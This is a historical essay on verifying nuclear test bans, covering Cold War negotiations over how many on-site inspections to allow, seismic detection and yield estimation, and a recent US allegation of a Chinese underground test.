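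Satellite images have not settled the matter either. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies examined images of Lop Nor and found nothing conclusive for or against the allegation, according to IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast as Arms Race Fears*. They noted that a test could have taken place somewhere the images did not cover. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from PISM, a Polish institute of international affairs, reported in mid-February that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the American claim. The United States may have secret intelligence that would strengthen its case, but the public seismic evidence is too weak to support an accusation on its own.

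The United States has since returned to the kind of experiment the Berkner Panel requested in 1959. On 30 September 2026, its National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear tests (*US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, The Straits Times, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to the allegation against China. Such experiments can show how modern instruments record a muffled explosion. Converting the result into a decoupling factor for a nuclear test is harder, because a bomb releases its energy in a far smaller volume than chemical explosives of the same yield.

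## The dispute over the number of on-site inspections

By early 1963 both superpowers accepted that a comprehensive ban would include some on-site inspections. The United States wanted seven a year on Soviet territory, the Soviet Union offered three, and the talks on a comprehensive ban never resolved this difference.

### How the figures changed

In 1959 neither side had settled on a number. Richards and Zavales explain that the Western powers wanted technical rules to trigger each inspection automatically, while the Soviet Union wanted governments to fix the number by political agreement. On 11 February 1960 the United States accepted an annual quota based on the number of unidentified seismic events. It asked to inspect about 30 percent of them, which it took to mean 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union, and offered the same number for the United States and Britain combined. The Soviet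 Union first named a figure on 26 July 1960, when it offered three, according to Jacobson and Stein.

American officials later gave a different reason for the figure of 20, which Burr and Montford describe as a 20 percent sample of unidentified events. Twenty inspections would then be 20 percent of 100 events, rather than 30 percent of about 67. By 1962 the United States had replaced the single figure with a range of 12 to 20. Arthur Dean, its chief negotiator since early 1961, explained the range in a letter that the American mission in New York cabled to Geneva (Dean (1963), *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*). The United States wanted one inspection for every five unidentified events, so it would ask for 12 if Soviet scientists were right that there were no more than 60 such events a year, and for 20 if there were 100.

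On 28 November 1961 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty without any inspections, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies", according to TIME's 1963 chronology of the talks. The United States lowered its demand to between eight and ten inspections in November 1962. The Soviet Union returned to its offer of two or three that December, and the United States came down to seven in February 1963.

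| Date | American request for inspections per year | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | about 20 | no figure |
| July 1960 | about 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12–20 | none |
| December 1962 | 8–10 | 2–3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2–3 |
| July 1963 | 7 | none |

Nikolai Fedorenko, the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations, told the Americans in January 1963 that halving their demand showed the earlier one was unfounded. The charge was unfair, because the new American count of Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 was only 40 percent of the old one. If 20 inspections had been right for the old count, eight would be right for the new one. But the new count does not explain the whole reduction. By February 1963 the administration also wanted to cover smaller events, and seven inspections would have covered only 12 percent of the 60 suspicious events that McNamara then expected each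 year.

The Soviet Union did not base its figure on the number of earthquakes. On 7 January 1963 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he still considered inspection unnecessary and had agreed to a quota only to remove the remaining differences. In a joint letter that April, Kennedy and Macmillan acknowledged that the two numbers came from "two different lines of reasoning" (State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963)).

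### What Dean told Kuznetsov

In his letter to Kennedy of 19 December 1962, Khrushchev said he was accepting an American offer. He wrote that Dean had told Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, that the United States might accept two to four inspections a year. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, dated 28 December, Kennedy (1963) replied that the only number Dean remembered mentioning was between eight and ten.

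Dean and Kuznetsov met in New York on 30 October, just after the Cuban missile crisis, and again on 7 November. The talks were informal and had no interpreter. William Foster, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave the official American version to the Geneva conference the following March (State Department's *Disto 1129 from Geneva, March 11*). According to Foster, Dean said at the first meeting that the United States had in mind "a small number" of inspections, and at the second he said eight to ten. A Soviet diplomat named Timerbaev then checked the numbers with Dean's aide, Alexander Akalovsky, and repeated eight to ten back to him. If Foster's account is accurate, the Soviet mission in New York knew the American number six weeks before Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy.

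Dean's account, written on 23 February 1963, differs from Foster's on what Kuznetsov said. Dean recalled answering "emphatically no" when Kuznetsov asked in October whether the United States could accept two or three "invitational" inspections. He wrote that in November Kuznetsov read out a memorandum in which Khrushchev demanded a maximum of two or three. Foster told the conference that at both meetings Kuznetsov had rejected all inspections.

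The two accounts may partly agree, because the United States did not count an invitational inspection, which the host can refuse, as an inspection. Dean found the memorandum so hedged that he could not tell whether inspectors would have a right to go. But if his memory was accurate, the Soviet Union had itself brought up the figure of two or three, and Khrushchev was not merely accepting something Dean had said when he wrote his letter in December.

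The Soviet version was also inconsistent. Khrushchev wrote of two to four inspections. In February Kuznetsov told the Geneva conference that Dean had agreed to three inspections and three automatic seismic stations. Dean said he had never been authorized to accept any automatic stations.

The two governments may have honestly misunderstood each other. "A small number" might have meant two or three to the Soviet government, which had never offered more than three, and eight to the US government, which had once asked for 20. Dean also talked in November about dividing Soviet territory into regions with and without earthquakes. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, he said that only two of the eight to ten inspections had to be in the regions without earthquakes. A listener could have mistaken those two for the total. However, Soviet officials dated Dean's offer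 to the October meeting, and Timerbaev had the correct total after the November meeting.

Khrushchev may instead have known the American position and used Dean's vague remark to present his own offer as a compromise. The American accounts cannot settle this, because they do not show what Kuznetsov reported to Moscow. Foster conceded in Geneva that there might have been a misunderstanding and said the United States regretted it.

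After this exchange, each government could believe that the other owed it a concession. In the Soviet account, Khrushchev had agreed to inspections to get a treaty, and the Americans had then tripled the number they demanded. Kennedy wrote that the United States had come down from between 12 and 20 inspections, and that he had hoped the Soviet Union would make an equivalent move from the two or three it had mentioned some time before.

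### What an inspection would consist of

Agreeing on a number would not have settled what inspectors could do. The State Department's *Editorial Note* lists ten private meetings between American, Soviet and later British officials from 14 to 31 January 1963. The Soviet side held that the other terms would be easy to settle once they had agreed on a number, but the Western side wanted to settle those terms first. On 16 January Fedorenko asked exactly how the number and position of automatic stations would affect the American quota (State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*). Foster doubted that there was an exact relationship and added that political judgements also played a part. The Soviet side ended the talks two weeks later and returned to the Geneva conference. American officials thought it hoped that other countries there would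 press the United States to give way.

#### Choosing the events

In 1958 the Soviet delegates wanted the treaty's control commission to decide on each inspection separately, with a veto for every member. The Soviet Union later gave up the veto, but "invitational" inspections would have restored it in another form. In 1962 the eight non-aligned countries at Geneva proposed letting the whole commission choose which events to inspect, and the Western powers rejected this. Under the American plan of January 1963, an international official would certify which events the network had located but not identified, and the United States and Britain would choose among those in the Soviet Union. The Soviet government could not object to inspections within their quota.

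The two sides came closer to agreeing on which events should be eligible for inspection. In February 1960 Semyon Tsarapkin, the chief Soviet negotiator, proposed excluding any event deeper than 60 kilometres, any event under the ocean that produced no sound waves in the water, and any foreshock or aftershock of a known earthquake. These rules would mostly have excluded real earthquakes, but the depth rule would also have excluded the Gnome explosion, whose depth was wrongly estimated at more than 60 kilometres.

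Khrushchev also implied in December 1962 that inspectors should go only to earthquake regions. Kennedy objected that an unidentified event in a region without earthquakes would be especially suspicious. He recognised that such an event might happen close to a secret military site, but thought the two sides could agree on how to handle this. Foster's agency proposed letting the host country exclude especially sensitive defence installations from a search. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963) replied that excluding any sizeable area would amount to a veto. They did not object to very small exclusions if inspectors could still get close enough to tell whether a test had occurred.

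#### The area and the team

Tsarapkin's proposal in 1960 would have allowed inspectors to search 200 square kilometres. In 1961 the United States asked for 200 or 500, assuming there would be 19 internationally staffed stations in the Soviet Union. With fewer stations nearby, analysts would locate events less accurately, and by January 1963 the Americans wanted 700 to 800 square kilometres, a circle about 15 kilometres in radius. A month later Foster's agency was prepared to accept 500, or 300 where it had good data on how fast seismic waves travelled.

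The Joint Chiefs cited an Air Force estimate that a 700-square-kilometre area would contain the true source two times out of three. They concluded that with the smaller areas, of 300 and 500 square kilometres, more than half of all inspections of real explosions would fail. If location errors follow a normal distribution, the 300-square-kilometre area would miss the explosion 62 percent of the time and the 500-square-kilometre area 46 percent. The Chiefs were therefore right about the smaller area and slightly too pessimistic about the larger one. They also did not account for the agency's plan to use the smaller area only where it could calculate locations more accurately.

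Under the American proposal of 1961, half of each inspection team in the Soviet Union would have come from the United States and Britain and half from countries allied with neither side, with an American or British leader. The draft treaty of August 1962 let an international official pick the members from many countries, excluding citizens of the host. The team would search from low-flying aircraft as well as on the ground. The Joint Chiefs wanted it to bring its own supplies and be able to stay for up to six months. The Soviet Union feared espionage, and an expedition on this scale was unlikely to ease that fear. The Americans offered to accept security measures on the journey if the inspectors could confirm that they had reached the right place.

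On 12 February 1963 Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, warned Adrian Fisher of the arms control agency that the US government lacked a clear position on many of these matters (Wiesner, *Memorandum from Wiesner to Fisher, February 12*). He listed open questions including the size of the area, the nationality of the team and whether a host could refuse an entire inspection. Fedorenko had complained in January that the Americans talked only in general terms, and Wiesner's list suggests that the complaint had some merit.

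### The black boxes

In September 1962 three American and three Soviet scientists proposed another way to gather evidence, using sealed automatic seismic stations that soon became known as "black boxes". The scientists were attending a London conference organised by Pugwash, a movement that brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. The stations would run unattended on Soviet territory, and foreign couriers would collect the records. The host could not easily tamper with the stations, and no foreign staff would have to live there.

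Khrushchev (1962) wrote to Kennedy on 28 September that the scientists were "already in agreement" and that the governments could therefore move quickly. Kennedy's reply, *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, called the idea worth developing and gave particular credit to two British scientists, Edward Bullard and William Penney. In December Khrushchev called the black boxes a British proposal that the United States had accepted, but Kennedy answered that his advisers had described them to him as a Soviet proposal. He added that none of the American scientists had represented the government or was a seismologist.

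At first the Soviet Union wanted the boxes to replace inspections as well as foreign-supervised stations. The United States thought the boxes could only reduce the number of events that needed inspecting. Each box would contain seismometers for rapid and slow vibrations and, in the American design, store two or three months of data. A box near the source of frequent earthquakes would record them clearly and help analysts show that they were natural. Kennedy complained that all three sites Khrushchev had suggested were outside the most active regions, and in January Khrushchev agreed to move two of them. The Soviet delegation also handed over a list of 73 permanent Soviet earthquake stations and offered to send data from all or some of them to an international centre.

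A box could also check the records from a country's own stations. This would have been the main use of the boxes in the United States, which already had many good stations, and the Americans suggested putting most of their boxes next to existing ones. Soviet scientists proposed three other American sites, in South Carolina, New Mexico and Washington state. All three areas had major nuclear weapons plants or laboratories, which may be why the Soviet scientists chose them.

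The two sides then disagreed about the number of boxes too. The United States first wanted ten in the Soviet Union and then seven, while the Soviet Union offered three. American negotiators were still holding out for more than three when Kennedy met his advisers on 18 February 1963, but both Wiesner, his science adviser, and the Atomic Energy Commission favoured having none (State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963)). Wiesner thought the boxes would add little to what the United States could detect from outside and would make the system much more complicated.

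### What three or seven inspections could catch

Suppose that the Soviet Union has 15 unidentified earthquakes a year, that inspectors choose events at random, and that an inspection never misses a test. With E earthquakes, n secret tests and k inspections, the chance of catching at least one test is

P = 1 − C(E, k) / C(E + n, k),

where C(a, k) is the number of ways to choose k events from a. The fraction is the chance that the inspectors choose only earthquakes.

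If there is one secret test among 15 earthquakes, three inspections of randomly chosen events have a 3/16, or 19 percent, chance of finding it, and seven have a 7/16, or 44 percent, chance. If there are five secret tests among the 15 earthquakes, three inspections have a 60 percent chance of finding at least one, because only 455 of the 1,140 ways to choose three events include no tests. Seven inspections have a 92 percent chance of finding at least one.

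A single test would therefore probably escape even seven inspections, while a series of five would run a serious risk of detection. Foster made roughly this argument to John McCone, by then director of the CIA, in February 1963. According to McCone's record of the conversation, the State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963), Foster said that the Soviet Union could probably hide one test or a few, but not a meaningful series.

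The result depends heavily on the number of earthquakes. The high end of the American estimate was 15 for magnitude 4.75 and above. McNamara's figure of 60 included smaller events. The Air Force expected about 150 suspicious events above magnitude 4.0, half of which would show some sign of being too deep for a bomb.

| Unidentified earthquakes per year | One test, 3 inspections | One test, 7 inspections | Five tests, 3 inspections | Five tests, 7 inspections |
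|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 19% | 44% | 60% | 92% |
| 60 | 5% | 11% | 22% | 45% |
| 150 | 2% | 5% | 9% | 21% |

Three inspections among 15 earthquakes are more likely to catch a series of five tests than seven inspections among 60. The size of the smallest explosion the treaty was meant to police therefore mattered at least as much as the difference between the American and Soviet quotas.

#### When inspections fail

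McNamara pointed out that catching a test required four things. The network had to detect it, the inspectors had to choose that event, the search area had to include the site, and the team had to find evidence there. In the example, only the choice of event can go wrong. If inspectors who choose a real test find evidence only half the time, the chance of catching a single test among 15 earthquakes falls to 9 percent with three inspections and 22 percent with seven. The chance of catching at least one of five tests falls to 34 percent with three inspections and 63 percent with seven.

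Colonel Smith, on the staff of General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, reached much lower figures (Smith, *Memorandum from Col. Smith to Gen. Taylor, February 18*). He gave five inspections a year 1 chance in 100 of discovering a violation on fairly conservative assumptions, and six inspections 3 chances in 100 on fairly liberal ones. The chance is also about 1 percent if there is one test among 150 earthquakes, five events are inspected, and an inspection of the test site succeeds a third of the time. Smith noticed that officials who knew the odds were low had begun to argue that secret underground tests could not change the military balance anyway. If that was true, he wrote, the United States did not need inspections, and the Soviet Union was right that the demand for them was mainly political.

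#### Intelligence and targeted selection

Inspectors would use other intelligence to narrow their choices rather than choose at random. Foster thought that this intelligence might clear as many as half of the unidentified events. If it cleared eight of the 15 earthquakes in the example, three perfect inspections would catch a single test 38 percent of the time and seven would catch it 88 percent of the time, about twice as often as without the intelligence. But Foster was relying largely on intercepted communications, and McCone told him the Soviet Union could prevent the interceptions by building land lines. The Joint Chiefs added that a cheater would adapt to any rule for clearing events. If the United States stopped suspecting the Arctic because testing there was difficult, it would give the Soviet Union a reason to test there.

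A cheater would have found it harder to get around the geography of Soviet earthquakes. According to Wiesner, 38 percent occurred in the Kurile Islands, north of Japan, and 35 percent in the nearby Kamchatka peninsula, so only about four of 15 unidentified earthquakes would be elsewhere in the country. A test outside these two areas would be one of about five unidentified events, and three inspections reserved for such events would have a 60 percent chance of catching it. To lower that chance, the Soviet Union would have to test in the two remote areas on its Pacific coast. This would constrain a cheater only if inspectors watched those areas too.

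Dean and Foster both argued that, under a small annual quota, the United States would have to keep one inspection in reserve until almost the end of each year, because otherwise the Soviet Union could test freely once the quota was used up. A quota of three would then leave only two inspections for most of the year.

### Why the gap stayed open

In the spring of 1963 Wiesner told Kennedy that the talks had reached "a complete impasse" (Wiesner, *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*). The U.S. government had considered falling back to five or six inspections, but he saw no evidence that the Soviet Union would accept that either. He could not tell whether Khrushchev had lost interest in a test ban, was driving a hard bargain, or was unable to go above three inspections for domestic political reasons.

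Wiesner thought that if the Soviet government wanted a treaty, a formula based on where Soviet earthquakes occurred could satisfy it. The United States would accept Khrushchev's three inspections a year for the whole country and ask for two more that it could use only in the Kurile Islands, which had no important military installations. He wrote that this would deter secret tests about as well as five inspections that could be used anywhere in the country.

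The example supports his claim. About six of the 15 earthquakes would be in the Kuriles and nine elsewhere. Two inspections in the Kuriles would have a 29 percent chance of detecting a single test there, and three inspections elsewhere would have a 30 percent chance of detecting one outside the Kuriles. Five inspections spread over the whole country would have a 31 percent chance of detecting a single test anywhere.

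Wiesner also suggested counting inspections over five years, an idea that non-aligned countries had raised at Geneva. The United States could make 15 inspections in the country as a whole, with no more than four in any year, and another 10 in the Kuriles, with no more than three in any year. Khrushchev could say that he had kept to an average of three a year in the country as a whole, while the United States could make up to seven inspections in a year with many suspicious events. The annual limits addressed a Soviet worry that the Americans would use all their inspections at once and then leave the treaty.

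The technical difference between the two quotas was real. In the example, raising the quota from three to seven cuts the chance that a series of five tests escapes from 40 percent to 8 percent. *Towards a Test Ban*, a Harvard Crimson editorial from March 1963, nevertheless argued that the difference could have no qualitative significance for either country. The United States had no agreed view of how high the chance of detection had to be, so its scientists could show that seven was better than three, but not that seven was enough or five too few. Wiesner's formula suggests that the two sides could have bridged most of the technical difference if they had both wanted to.

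There is good evidence that they also bargained badly. The United States publicly insisted on seven inspections while privately considering five or six. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, told the February meeting that the Soviet Union would never go above five, and Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, did not want to reopen the numbers. In April, Kennedy and Macmillan told Khrushchev that both sides might be unwilling to move because they could concede a point and still not get a treaty. Confusion over Arthur Dean's remarks made this worse, and the two sides spent time arguing over black boxes, which were of little value. None of this shows that Khrushchev would have accepted five inspections.

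Domestic limits are easier to document on the American side. The Joint Chiefs wrote in February that they had never approved a quota below 12 to 20, and a treaty also needed the consent of a sceptical Senate. Kennedy might have struggled to defend even seven inspections, and each further concession would have lost him support. Wiesner could only guess about the limits on the Soviet side. Khrushchev described his quota as a concession with no technical purpose, which may mean that he had trouble justifying it at home or just that he was bargaining hard.

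Wiesner sent a longer version of his proposal on 19 June to Averell Harriman, who would lead the American delegation in Moscow. When the talks opened there on 15 July, Khrushchev said he would no longer allow any inspections, including the two or three he had offered in December. Better bargaining might have produced an agreed number during the winter, before Khrushchev withdrew his offer, but the procedures that would have made an inspection useful were still unsettled in July.

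## How seismology changed the argument about Soviet cheating

On 7 July 1962 the Department of Defense released the first results of Project Vela, which implied that underground tests might be easier to detect and identify than earlier studies had suggested. A week later Arthur Dean, arriving at the Geneva airport for the disarmament talks, reportedly said that control posts inside the Soviet Union might become unnecessary if countries without nuclear weapons helped with the monitoring. Washington corrected him the same day. Its message, quoted in an editorial note in the State Department's published records, said the results were promising but had not led the United States to give up control posts or ask for fewer inspections.

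Dean had a point about the posts, because better distant stations made it less important to have stations near a Soviet test, at least for detecting an event. They did much less to distinguish explosions from earthquakes, so the case for inspections remained. Khrushchev ignored the difference between detecting an event and identifying it. On 25 July he told Ambassador Llewellyn Thompson that the United States could detect anything from outside, and noted that it had detected and publicised a Soviet underground test that Moscow had not announced. Thompson predicted in his report, which the State Department has published, that Khrushchev would accept one or two inspections a year at most, and probably none, even if the United States gave up the posts.

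### The policy review of 1962

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat with long experience of nuclear policy, saw less reason to change anything. "Scientific findings don't change fundamental principles," he said, according to TIME, referring to the principle of international control. Dean Rusk expected such resistance. He told the British foreign secretary, Lord Home, that leading members of Congress would need considerable education about the new results. He also said that Vela would certainly not remove the need for inspections entirely (the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*).

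Better seismology could, in theory, satisfy people who wanted to know whether the Soviets were cheating, but not those who wanted inspections as a matter of principle. Kennedy's advisers discussed this on 1 August in a meeting that he secretly recorded, and *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali, 2001) provides a transcript. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, asked John McCloy, a former disarmament adviser, to imagine a major advance that let the United States identify every seismic event without visiting the site. McCloy replied that he wanted verification, whatever form it took: "I've got to know whether they are cheating". Bundy said that some people wanted inspections in order to establish the principle.

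The control posts had become partly a matter of principle. At a meeting on 30 July, Kennedy understood that the new data would allow a network of 50 stations worldwide instead of 180, with 5 inside the Soviet Union instead of 19. He asked William Foster whether the data from the proposed system mattered. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting With President Kennedy*, Foster answered that the political aspect was important but the data were not. He agreed that the United States could give up international monitoring of the posts if it had to.

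Two days later Foster reported on a breakfast with several senators. Richard Russell, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee, had accepted that the new science probably justified some reduction in inspections, but he would vigorously fight any treaty that gave up international supervision of the posts. Russell was firmest about the posts, whose data Foster thought unimportant. With fewer posts on Soviet territory, though, analysts would identify explosions slightly less well and locate them less accurately.

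Some of the caution was also reasonable for technical reasons. Robert Lovett, a former Secretary of Defense whom Kennedy had asked to review the results, said the scientists had confirmed that there was no breakthrough. He had lived through the Conference of Experts and its aftermath, and he warned that preliminary figures could change again. The estimate of Soviet earthquakes had just fallen by more than half, so he had little reason to assume that the latest one was final.

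#### Why the Soviet Union would cheat

Kennedy was more interested in what secret tests could achieve. He argued that the Soviet Union would gain little from small underground explosions and would run a real risk if inspectors could make six or eight visits a year. "Why should they cheat under those conditions?" he asked. McCloy answered that a country that kept experimenting would always gain on one that had stopped, and that the gains might add up over the years.

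Leland Haworth of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had told the meeting on 30 July that cheating would not give the Soviet Union a decisive technical advance. He was more concerned that Soviet laboratories would keep producing new ideas if their scientists knew they could try them out underground. The Soviet Union would benefit most if it then left the treaty suddenly and tested them all. John McCone's record of the discussion, *Memorandum for the File Prepared by McCone, August 21*, says that even five years of cheating below the detection threshold would not change the nuclear balance, and that the United States could catch up in a year or two if it kept its laboratories active. Nobody expressed grave concern about cheating under a treaty with reasonable verification. McCone had long objected to unpoliced test bans, so he had little reason to understate his colleagues' worries.

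Bundy thought the Soviet Union was more likely to keep its laboratories busy with permitted work and then openly abandon the treaty. Kennedy replied that this was an argument against any test ban.

#### The two drafts

The Western powers used the new findings mainly to simplify the network in the comprehensive draft they submitted on 27 August. Each country would run its own stations, supervised by an international commission with four Western, four Eastern and seven non-aligned members. The commission would also build and staff several stations. Dean was glad to be rid of the earlier plan, which by one estimate would have cost $3 billion to build and needed 35,000 people. Bundy thought these figures had never been reliable.

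The United States still demanded inspections but left the number blank. Rusk had argued that if the Americans named a figure while the Soviet Union was refusing all inspections, the neutral countries would try to bargain it down (the State Department's *Memorandum of NSC Meeting, July 27*). The second draft, for a partial ban, required no posts or inspections on Soviet soil. Foster later told senators that the two drafts gave the Soviet Union a difficult choice. It could accept inspections and ban all tests, or refuse inspections and look unreasonable if it also rejected the partial ban.

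Dean himself had at first advised against offering the partial ban. He feared that once the tests that caused fallout stopped, world opinion would push the United States into an unverified moratorium on underground tests as well.

### From large tests to small ones

Paul Nitze's panel estimated that the network in the comprehensive draft could detect explosions as small as 1.5 to 3 kt in tuff and 10 to 20 kt in alluvium. Nitze presented the case for the treaty to a Senate subcommittee in September. Its chairman, John Stennis, opened by asking whether technology could yet ensure "rigid and foolproof enforcement." Nitze did not claim that it could. In his testimony, printed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Arms Control and Disarmament* (1962), he said that explosions below 3 kt would let a state effectively study most of the important scientific principles of nuclear weapons and make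 its weapons cheaper and more efficient. He also said that the Soviet Union could fire shots of 2 or 3 kt in alluvium with some confidence that the network would miss them, and that a large cavity could hide well over 10 kt, though it would be difficult and expensive to build.

Nitze also revealed that the new network would be less sensitive than the one the United States had proposed in April 1961. With the latest technology, the older design could have detected explosions in alluvium down to 7 kt. McCone had foreseen trouble with this on 1 August, when he said that Vela was originally meant to lower or remove the threshold below which tests could escape detection. But the government had already removed the threshold from the treaty, and was using the new technology to ask for fewer stations rather than to detect smaller tests.

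The Department of Defense nevertheless supported the comprehensive treaty. It expected the American lead in warheads to last longer under a ban than with unlimited testing. It also worried about the spread of nuclear weapons. Foster told the same hearing that more than ten additional countries could acquire a few within a decade. Nitze concluded that these dangers outweighed the risk of undetected Soviet tests, so he could support the treaty while accepting much the same facts about small explosions as its opponents.

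By the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's hearings in March 1963, the argument had moved further towards small and muffled explosions. Carl Romney could now give a fairly encouraging account of how well the network would detect tamped shots in granite and tuff. But according to Richards and Zavales, he also testified that decoupling could weaken a signal by a factor of 200. Even the tenfold gain from Vela's best borehole seismometers would leave such a signal 20 times too weak.

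None of these objections was new. Teller had defended the value of small weapons in 1958, and Albert Latter had proposed the large cavity in 1959. But in 1959 opponents could also say that the Geneva network would fail to identify many ordinary explosions below 20 kt. Vela's findings had weakened that argument by 1963, so opponents relied more on the possibility of secret tests that were very small, in soft ground or in a cavity. Their case now also depended on such tests being practical and worth the risk.

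Opposition persisted even as the technical case for it narrowed. On 31 January 1963, Teller told a group of influential Republican congressmen that accepting the Soviet proposals would amount to an unpoliced moratorium. Richards and Zavales conclude that Congress would probably not have supported a comprehensive treaty even if the two governments had agreed on how many inspections to allow.

### How the partial ban avoided the dispute

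The American delegation to Moscow in July 1963 included one seismologist, Frank Press. The Americans tried to arrange meetings between him and Soviet seismologists, but their hosts said the seismologists were all out of town or otherwise unavailable. Within days the negotiators had given up on banning underground tests and turned to the partial ban. They no longer had to agree on how many earthquakes resembled explosions, whether anyone could dig a cavity large enough to muffle a test, or how many inspectors could visit.

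In September, J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, defended the treaty in an exchange with Senator Vance Hartke, printed in the Congressional Record as *Mr. Fulbright. The On-Site Inspections* (1963). He explained that the long argument over inspections had concerned underground tests, which the treaty did not cover. "The treaty is self-policing," he said. Teller had ridiculed the same claim in 1958, but Fulbright applied it only to tests in the air, the sea and space. He admitted that some of these might be small enough to go undetected, but said they would not affect the balance of power.

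Hartke also raised the Soviet record of broken promises. Opponents had circulated a claim that the Soviet Union had violated 50 of its 52 agreements. Fulbright replied that some of these violations were minor, such as a postponed grant to Yugoslavia, and that there had been relatively few serious ones since Stalin's death. His main argument was that the United States would notice a violation and could respond before it fell behind. Because detection was reliable, this argument did not depend on Soviet honesty. Nobody could make the same argument about underground tests with much confidence.

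#### Teller, McCone and the Joint Chiefs

The partial ban helps show which opponents had been worried mainly about cheating. McCone had backed an atmospheric ban since Eisenhower first proposed one in 1959. According to a note to McCone's *Memorandum for the Record*, Lewis Strauss complained to him about the Moscow treaty on 22 July, and McCone answered that he could not now oppose it.

Teller opposed the treaty anyway. He told the Senate that the United States needed atmospheric tests to learn more about the effects of nuclear weapons, and that by consenting to the treaty senators would "have given away the future safety of this country". He now objected to what the treaty would stop the United States from doing, so better detection could not have won him over. John Foster, who directed the Livermore laboratory, also urged rejection on technical and military grounds. Norris Bradbury, his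 counterpart at Los Alamos, supported the treaty on condition that the government pursued a vigorous programme of underground tests.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff had also wanted tests in every environment. Kennedy was discussing their opposition by 9 July, before the Moscow talks opened, according to the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library and Museum's *John F. Kennedy Library releases 1963 Presidential Recording on Nuclear Test* (2007). In August their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, told the Senate that they would support the treaty with four safeguards:

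- an extensive programme of underground tests to improve the American arsenal
- modern weapons laboratories and research programmes
- the ability to resume atmospheric tests promptly if the Soviet Union broke the treaty
- better means of monitoring the treaty and detecting violations.

Only the last of these dealt with detection. The others protected weapons development and prepared for a sudden Soviet withdrawal. Kennedy accepted all four. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the AEC and favoured a test ban, later wrote that this may have secured the Chiefs' testimony but did great harm to disarmament.

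The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September 1963, the date Burr and Montford give. Richards and Zavales give 29 September, but that was a Sunday. Detection was only one reason for the large majority. Fallout had also made atmospheric tests unpopular, the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and the treaty let weapons designers continue testing underground. Over the next three decades, the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

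### The accusation that Soviet tests were too large

The next major dispute was about yield. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kt from March 1976. Neither country ratified it until 1990, but both said they would respect the limit. In January 1984 the Reagan administration reported to Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation", though it admitted the evidence was ambiguous.

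The evidence depended on the conversion from magnitude to yield, the same step that had misled Romney in 1959. By the relation that seismologists later published for Semipalatinsk, a permitted explosion of 150 kt has a magnitude of

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀150 ≈ 6.08.

An analyst who uses the Nevada relation for the same explosion gets

log₁₀Y = (6.08 − 3.92)/0.81 ≈ 2.67,

or about 470 kt. A fully legal test would seem to be three times over the limit.

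American analysts knew that the rock beneath Nevada is hotter and weakens seismic waves more than the rock beneath Kazakhstan does, so they subtracted a correction, known as the bias, from Soviet magnitudes before estimating the yield. The dispute was about how large this correction should be. According to the published relations, the right correction at 150 kt is 0.4 magnitude units, and a smaller one makes the Soviet Union appear to be cheating.

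| Correction subtracted from the magnitude | Apparent yield of a 150 kt Soviet test |
|---|---|
| none | 470 kt |
| 0.2 | 260 kt |
| 0.3 | 200 kt |
| 0.4 | 150 kt |

Lynn Sykes and Jack Evernden, two American seismologists, argued in 1982 that the allegations resulted from a mistaken calibration and that no Soviet test had exceeded the limit. In 1986 the CIA increased its correction by only about 0.08 of a magnitude, which was enough to lower its yield estimates by about 20 percent. The administration nevertheless repeated the charge of a likely violation in 1987.

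American officials said that even with the right correction, an individual estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, so a 150 kt test might appear to be anything from 75 to 300 kt. If a country tests repeatedly at the limit, about half of its tests will seem to exceed it. Analysts therefore had to look at the whole series. The Office of Technology Assessment did this in its 1988 study and found the pattern of Soviet yields consistent with a 150 kt limit.

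Better measurements showed that the accusation of Soviet cheating was probably wrong, whereas in 1963 they had mainly shown what an outside observer could detect. The correction came slowly, partly because the official estimates were secret and outside scientists could not check them. The Soviet Union could have helped by disclosing the yields of a few past explosions, which scientists could have used to calibrate their estimates of the rest.

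### American instruments in Kazakhstan

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations around each country's main test site. By July, American scientists were recording at Karkaralinsk, within a few hundred kilometres of the Semipalatinsk test site, and two more stations followed. For years, Soviet leaders would accept instruments under foreign supervision only on narrow terms. Mikhail Gorbachev's government invited such instruments in without a treaty, while observing its own test moratorium.

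The stations gave Western seismologists their first direct measurements from the region. The ground was quiet, and rapid vibrations travelled well through the hard rock, which mattered because a cavity muffles rapid vibrations less than slow ones. In September 1987 the scientists recorded chemical explosions of only 10 and 20 tons there. The stations could not police the Soviet Union, however, because they were few, their sites were known, and the hosts had them switched off during the nuclear tests when Soviet testing resumed in February 1987.

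The project also had some political effect. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding American tests above 1 kt if the Soviet Union also stopped such tests and accepted monitoring stations on its territory. The House dropped the measure in October, just before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik. The Reagan administration did not want a comprehensive ban while the United States relied on nuclear weapons, so proof that stations in Kazakhstan worked did not remove its main objection.

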